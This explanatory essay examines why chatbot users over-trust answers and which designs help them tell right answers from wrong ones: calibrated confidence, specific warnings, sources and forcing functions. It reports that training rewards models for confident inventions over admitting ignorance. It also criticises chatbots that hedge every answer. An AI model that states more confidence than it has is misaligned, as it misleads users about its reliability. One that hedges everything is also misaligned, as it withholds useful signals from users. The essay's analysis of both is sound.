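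As chatbots become more accurate than their users on more subjects, more people will make the result worse by applying their own judgment. A general warning about overreliance can lower these people's accuracy, unlike a check against a better source.

### Bias or a sensible saving of effort

Checking takes effort, and a user can be right to skip it when errors are rare or harmless, although calling the resulting mistakes a bias suggests that the user should have behaved differently. The critics accept part of this argument. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues note that following AI advice is usually rational.

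Participants could have been delegating sensibly even though the tool was unreliable, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue about their own results. The participants didn't know that somebody had picked the questions to make the AI fail, and they never learned which answers were wrong. If chatbots had usually given them right answers before, they had some reason to expect right answers here.

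Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it implies a cause. They argue that several different mechanisms can make people do worse with computer support, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address all of them. For example, people may reasonably infer from an aid's silence that an event is unlikely. If the aid announces 94% of events and gives no false alarms, its silence lowers the probability of an event by a factor of about 17, so a busy person has good reason to look elsewhere.

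Laziness doesn't easily explain one example from mammography. In 2013, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues analysed how 50 mammogram readers performed with software that marks suspicious areas. The software raised detection of fairly easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while lowering detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six best readers. Six readers are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that an aid can change how even skilled people interpret what they see.

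The case for calling overreliance a bias is strongest in Skitka's experiment. The students had evidence on the screen that they knew to be infallible, and people without the aid used that evidence almost perfectly. Still, the aided students also had a joystick task to attend to, and missing an event had no consequences for them outside the experiment. The pilots who shut down an engine are harder to excuse, because they broke a rule they endorsed. A simulated engine fire is worth checking, though they may have felt they had no time to look further.

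If people skip checks to save effort, they should check more when more is at stake, and to some extent they do. Shaw and Nave paid one group $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. People in this group who opened the chat rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often. Their *d*′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the other group, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong as well as more willing to reject advice. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

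Saving effort doesn't explain why people became more confident. Someone who skips a check because it isn't worth the time should know that the answer may be wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the chatbot rated their confidence at 65% and got 46% right, while people with it rated their confidence at 77% and got about 51% right. People were overconfident even without the chatbot, and somewhat more so with it. They may have been more confident partly because they believed chatbots are generally accurate, but in the third experiment people were just as confident on questions where the chatbot was wrong.

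The two views therefore explain different parts of the behaviour. Leaving most answers unchecked is often a sensible way to save effort. The bias is in later forgetting that an answer is unchecked, and in failing to check even when the evidence is readily available and an error would be serious.

### Telling people to verify everything

In a follow-up in the same report, Skitka tested advice much like the notices under chatbots' text boxes. Another 144 students used the flight simulator, alone or in pairs. In training, some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction from the aid.

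| Training | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.8 |
| "You must check" | 3.3 |
| "You must check", with an explanation of the errors | 2.6 |

Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second person helping to monitor the screen had a detectable effect. The difference between "can" and "must" was too small to distinguish from chance, although with only 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Explaining the errors reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but no form of training reduced the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

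Anthropic's "Please double-check responses" resembles the "Verify" prompt and is unlikely to work much better on people using a chatbot to save time. Premise 2, that users must check every answer, is mostly false as a description of what they do. Few users lose the chatbot's value by checking too much. They are more likely to lose it by accepting errors, and to be more confident in those errors than they would have been in their own guesses.

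Even a user who checked every answer as advised would spread her attention evenly over hundreds of answers, nearly all of them right, and people are worst at spotting errors under those conditions. She would probably catch more of the errors that matter by checking a few answers properly and remembering that she hadn't checked the rest.

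## Helping users tell which answers to check

A user who wants to check only a few answers has to choose which ones. She can often judge how much harm an error would do. To judge how likely each answer is to be wrong, she needs a sign that appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but according to premise 1 of the checking argument, no such sign exists. Developers and researchers have tried to supply one by changing what the model writes or how the program displays the text. Such a change can help her tell wrong answers from right ones, or it can just make her doubt every answer a little more, which doesn't help her choose.

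### Confidence scores that sort the answers

Suppose a chatbot gives an analyst 120 figures and labels 100 of them "99% sure" and the other 20 "60% sure". If it is calibrated, about one figure in the first group and eight in the second are wrong. Checking a figure takes her 2 minutes, correcting an error takes 10 minutes, and each error she misses loses her 100 minutes.

| What she checks | Time lost on average |
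|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 minutes |
| All 120 figures | 330 minutes |
| Only the 20 marked "60% sure" | 220 minutes |

The labels save her almost two hours compared with checking everything, even though she misses one error.

Suppose a second chatbot produces the same figures but writes "92.5% sure" beside every one. It is calibrated too, since 111 of the 120 are right, but its labels don't help her choose which figures to check, so she needs at least 330 minutes. A third chatbot writes "95%" on the first group and "90%" on the second. It is badly calibrated, but once she has learned that its 90% answers are often wrong, she can work as fast as with the first chatbot. For selective checking, the labels must above all separate the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. Their exact values matter when she decides whether she can leave the more reliable group unchecked.

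### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue that tests reward guessing. They also explain where the wrong guesses come from. A model that can't tell a true statement from a false one can't reliably write the true one either. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

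*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a separate proof by Xu and colleagues (2024), which concludes that no language model can answer every possible question correctly. Neither result means that a model must give wrong answers without warning, because it can decline to answer or express doubt.

Models have some information about which of their answers are doubtful. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Training a model as an assistant can damage this calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on a set of exam questions. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before that training and 7.4 afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests this happens because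 people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A model can therefore earn a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance.

Tests that let a model decline to answer show how much of this information reaches users in 2026. On Artificial Analysis's factual test, Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered about 88% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 31% for Claude Fable 5.1. On a different test, the share for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 82%. So premise 1 is mostly false of some models on these questions and mostly true of others. But declining is a cruder signal than a stated probability, and the shares may differ in ordinary use.

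A model that declines to answer also withholds some answers that would have been right. Fable 5.1 got about 9 percentage points more of the questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 points more wrong. If the two models know roughly the same things, Fable 5.1 was right on about a third of the extra questions it attempted. A user who can check would rather see those answers clearly marked as doubtful than not see them or see them stated as confidently as the rest.

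Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because most tests would still reward guessing if developers only added a few more tests for hallucination. They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can learn to answer only above a given level of confidence. If models learned this well, users could set the level themselves, for example at 60% when looking for ideas and 95% when preparing a contract.

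### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says they should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does. They should express more of it when they are less sure and when an error would do more harm. If a large part of an answer is uncertain, the model can add a qualifier near that part or at the end. For quantities, it should use round numbers or a range. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the model may write "over 100", but "127" counts as a violation. An exact figure suggests that somebody has counted, so the wrong numbers of elevator operators could mislead Evans's readers in this way.

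The Spec ranks results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five results score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A model that is right with probability *p* scores 4*p* on average by answering confidently, 1 + 2*p* by hedging and 2 by declining. Answering confidently is then best when *p* is above 50% and declining is best when it is below, so hedging never beats both. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, hedging is best between 50% and 83%. Lowering that score further widens the range in which the model should hedge.

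The Spec's default is for models to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Such phrases read more naturally, but one user may take "I think" to mean 60% and another 90%. The analyst with 120 figures would benefit from asking for percentages.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (Fortune, 2026). It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also compares relying on an AI without checking to relying on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or a domain expert, which people do even when they can't easily verify the information. It says such dependence can be healthy if the source is reliable enough and people's trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability", as when someone has good reason to expect her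 encyclopedia to be accurate.

This is close to the reliabilist answer to premise 2, and it fits badly with the notice under the text box, where Anthropic asks users to double-check responses. Encyclopedias don't print such a notice under every entry. The notice would fit the constitution better if it described where Claude is reliable and where it isn't.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both describe aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI call the Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, which presents tests of how well models follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

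### What it costs to hedge every answer

A company that fears blame for errors may be tempted to have its chatbot hedge every answer. Both developers consider this a fault. The Spec treats a needless "if I remember correctly" before a correct answer as a minor error, and Anthropic's constitution criticises "hedge-everything" help. Hedging every answer annoys users, and it also prevents them from using the hedges to tell which answers to check.

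Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a user checks only the hedged answers, spending 2 minutes on each and catching every error among them.

| Answers with a hedge | Answers she checks | Errors she finds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 100 | 33 hours |
| 90% of the wrong ones, 80% of the right ones | 810 | 90 | 27 hours |
| 60% of the wrong ones, 5% of the right ones | 105 | 60 | 3.5 hours |

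The chatbot in the last row hedges fewer of its errors, but a user finds about 17 errors per hour of checking, compared with 3 for the chatbot that hedges everything. Among its unhedged answers, 4.5% are still wrong, which may be acceptable for a quiz but is too high for a court filing.

A standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which ones to check. At most, newcomers learn from it that errors exist.

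Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of whether people notice and check a chatbot's errors, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a study they cite by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice as often as students who didn't. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, people became more sceptical of AI in general but were still influenced as much as before by the particular false claims it had made.

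Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson compared a disclaimer with two other designs in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Their 400 participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. One group saw a disclaimer with the advice, another saw highlighting on the parts of the text the model was least certain about, and a third got an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion. The interventions reduced overreliance, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

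Companies keep using general notices partly because they are easy to add. They may also hope that a notice limits their liability, but Blanchard and colleagues think it offers little protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

Warnings about specific weaknesses seem to work better. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong in three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions helped people catch the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate, so they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A chatbot's warning might read "often wrong about old statistics", which would have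 given Evans more information than a line asking him to check important facts. However, developers would have to measure errors by topic and update the warnings with every model, and Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared warnings across different kinds of content.

### Getting the model's doubt across to the user

Users may never learn how likely a model's answer is to be right, even when the model has a good internal estimate. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers then compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers. Participants overestimated the answers' accuracy, and they were worse than the model's probabilities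 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence, although the added length didn't make the answers more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models word their explanations to match their internal confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Both gaps narrowed. This is among the best evidence that premise 1 is partly a fault of presentation, since the models' internal confidence already indicated which answers were doubtful. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the gaps may be a different size in newer models. The method also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which chatbot users don't have.

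The wording of uncertainty also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Overreliance on wrong answers fell but didn't disappear. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

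Higher accuracy is a better result than lower reliance, but it doesn't prove that users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If an AI is wrong often enough, people become more accurate by doubting all its answers. The researchers also decided where the engine would express doubt. A real chatbot that writes "I'm not sure" as often before right answers as before wrong ones wouldn't help its users tell which answers to check.

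Highlighting has produced conflicting results. In an experiment by Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), people compared cars using a search tool based on a language model. Those who saw colours marking how confident the model was in the information spotted wrong information much more often than people without the colours and made better choices, though most other measures stayed the same. Bo and colleagues found no such overall benefit.

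The difference may come from what the highlighting marked. A model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and a word can get a low probability because another would fit equally well, as with "about" and "roughly". When the low-probability text is a number, such as the size of a car's boot, the fact itself is uncertain, and the user knows what to look up. In a chain of reasoning, the model may assign a high probability to every word and still make a bad inference.

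### Sources and evidence on the screen

A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, though it doesn't show whether the answer is doubtful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot whose answers came with or without explanations and sources. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. A contradiction shows that there is an error, because at least one of the two statements must be false. It takes no extra work to produce, but users can't count on seeing one, since a wrong answer can have a consistent explanation.

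The effect of sources is harder to explain, because people clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence* that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their content. The researchers had selected good sources, but on the open web, a respectable link beside a figure it doesn't support, like the one Evans found for Japan, could reassure anyone who doesn't open it.

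Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with a language model's verdict of true or false, its certainty score, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

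Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones (*d*′ of about 1.0). They could clearly tell the two apart, though far from perfectly, even with the evidence available. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Rejecting a verdict also took no effort, because participants who clicked "more research" didn't have to do any.

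The certainty scores misled participants, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts in each group were wrong. Using a confidence score is sensible if the model is calibrated, but these participants had no way to know that the scores did not indicate which verdicts were right. A user of a real chatbot cannot know whether its confidence is informative either until she has compared it with the chatbot's results.

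In an early version of the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge whether the claims were true or false, with no time limit. Several participants read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the task to make people use the AI's output. The verdict added nothing when decisive evidence was at hand, as the information version of the checking argument predicts. In that case, the useful part of such a system is the search that finds the right documents.

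### Explanations that people can check

In the experiment on sources, explanations made people rely more on the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, although many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's errors. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues add that people who saw explanations rated the answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions.

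Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most don't. For example, a list of the words that led an AI to call a review fake doesn't show whether the review is fake. They make an exception for tasks such as solving a maze, where the explanation can be the route itself (a "witness", in the terms of certifying algorithms). Anyone can follow a drawn route and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than solving the maze.

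In five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones, where people could find the exit about as easily as they could study the explanation. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they stood to gain, as the checking rule recommends. If so, some apparent blind trust is a response to explanations that take too long to check.

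The fact-checking experiment fits this view, though it doesn't prove it. One group saw a written explanation justifying the AI's verdict, another saw one explaining its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty score. *d*′ was about 1.0 in all three groups, so the explanations neither helped people discriminate nor misled them. But 83% of the people without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations referred to specific passages in the documents, and some participants used them to find flaws in the AI's reasoning. The explanations may have saved people some reading without making them less accurate.

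### Making people stop before they accept

If people skip checks out of habit, a program can interrupt them. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos called such interruptions cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace to reduce a meal's carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide before they saw the advice, another made them ask for it, and a third made them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

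A forcing function that treats every answer alike has the same weakness as a standing notice. It can make users think, but it doesn't show them which answers to check. A 30-second wait before each of the analyst's 120 figures would take an hour, while waiting only before the 20 doubtful ones would take ten minutes. Asking people to give their own answer first also works only when they have one, and chatbot users often don't.

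A program can instead make people look at the evidence before they see the answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, built a system for food scientists that shows the facts it has retrieved from a database before it shows the chatbot's answer. They had watched five people use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it, and saw them focus on the answer and trust the tables too much. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the program looked up gout but failed to recognise spinach as a search term, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table. With the new system, six researchers examined the evidence first and traced several discrepancies to their source. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it shows that people can work this way but not that they catch more errors.

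Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested simpler tools on 477 people, as McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each participant asked a supposedly new AI health assistant one question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. One group saw a small warning icon. Two others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and one of these groups had to click it before continuing. A fourth group had neither tool. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half clicked it when doing so was optional. People also believed the chatbot more readily when it was more conversational, much as a warm style made people agree with wrong answers in another experiment.

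People who choose to click the button may already be more sceptical, so some of the difference may not be due to the button. A larger problem is that every answer in the experiment was false, so anything that lowered trust counted as an improvement, even a tool that would have made people doubt correct answers just as much. To show that it helps users tell true answers from false ones, the button would have to raise trust in the true ones as well as lower it in the false ones. This should be possible because a button that looks up evidence, unlike a warning icon, gives different results for different answers.

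No tool of this kind can reveal every error. Lee and colleagues found that their users could recognise a gap in the database only if they already knew the missing fact. If the evidence on the screen shows no sign of an error and the user knows nothing that contradicts the answer, she has no reason to look further.
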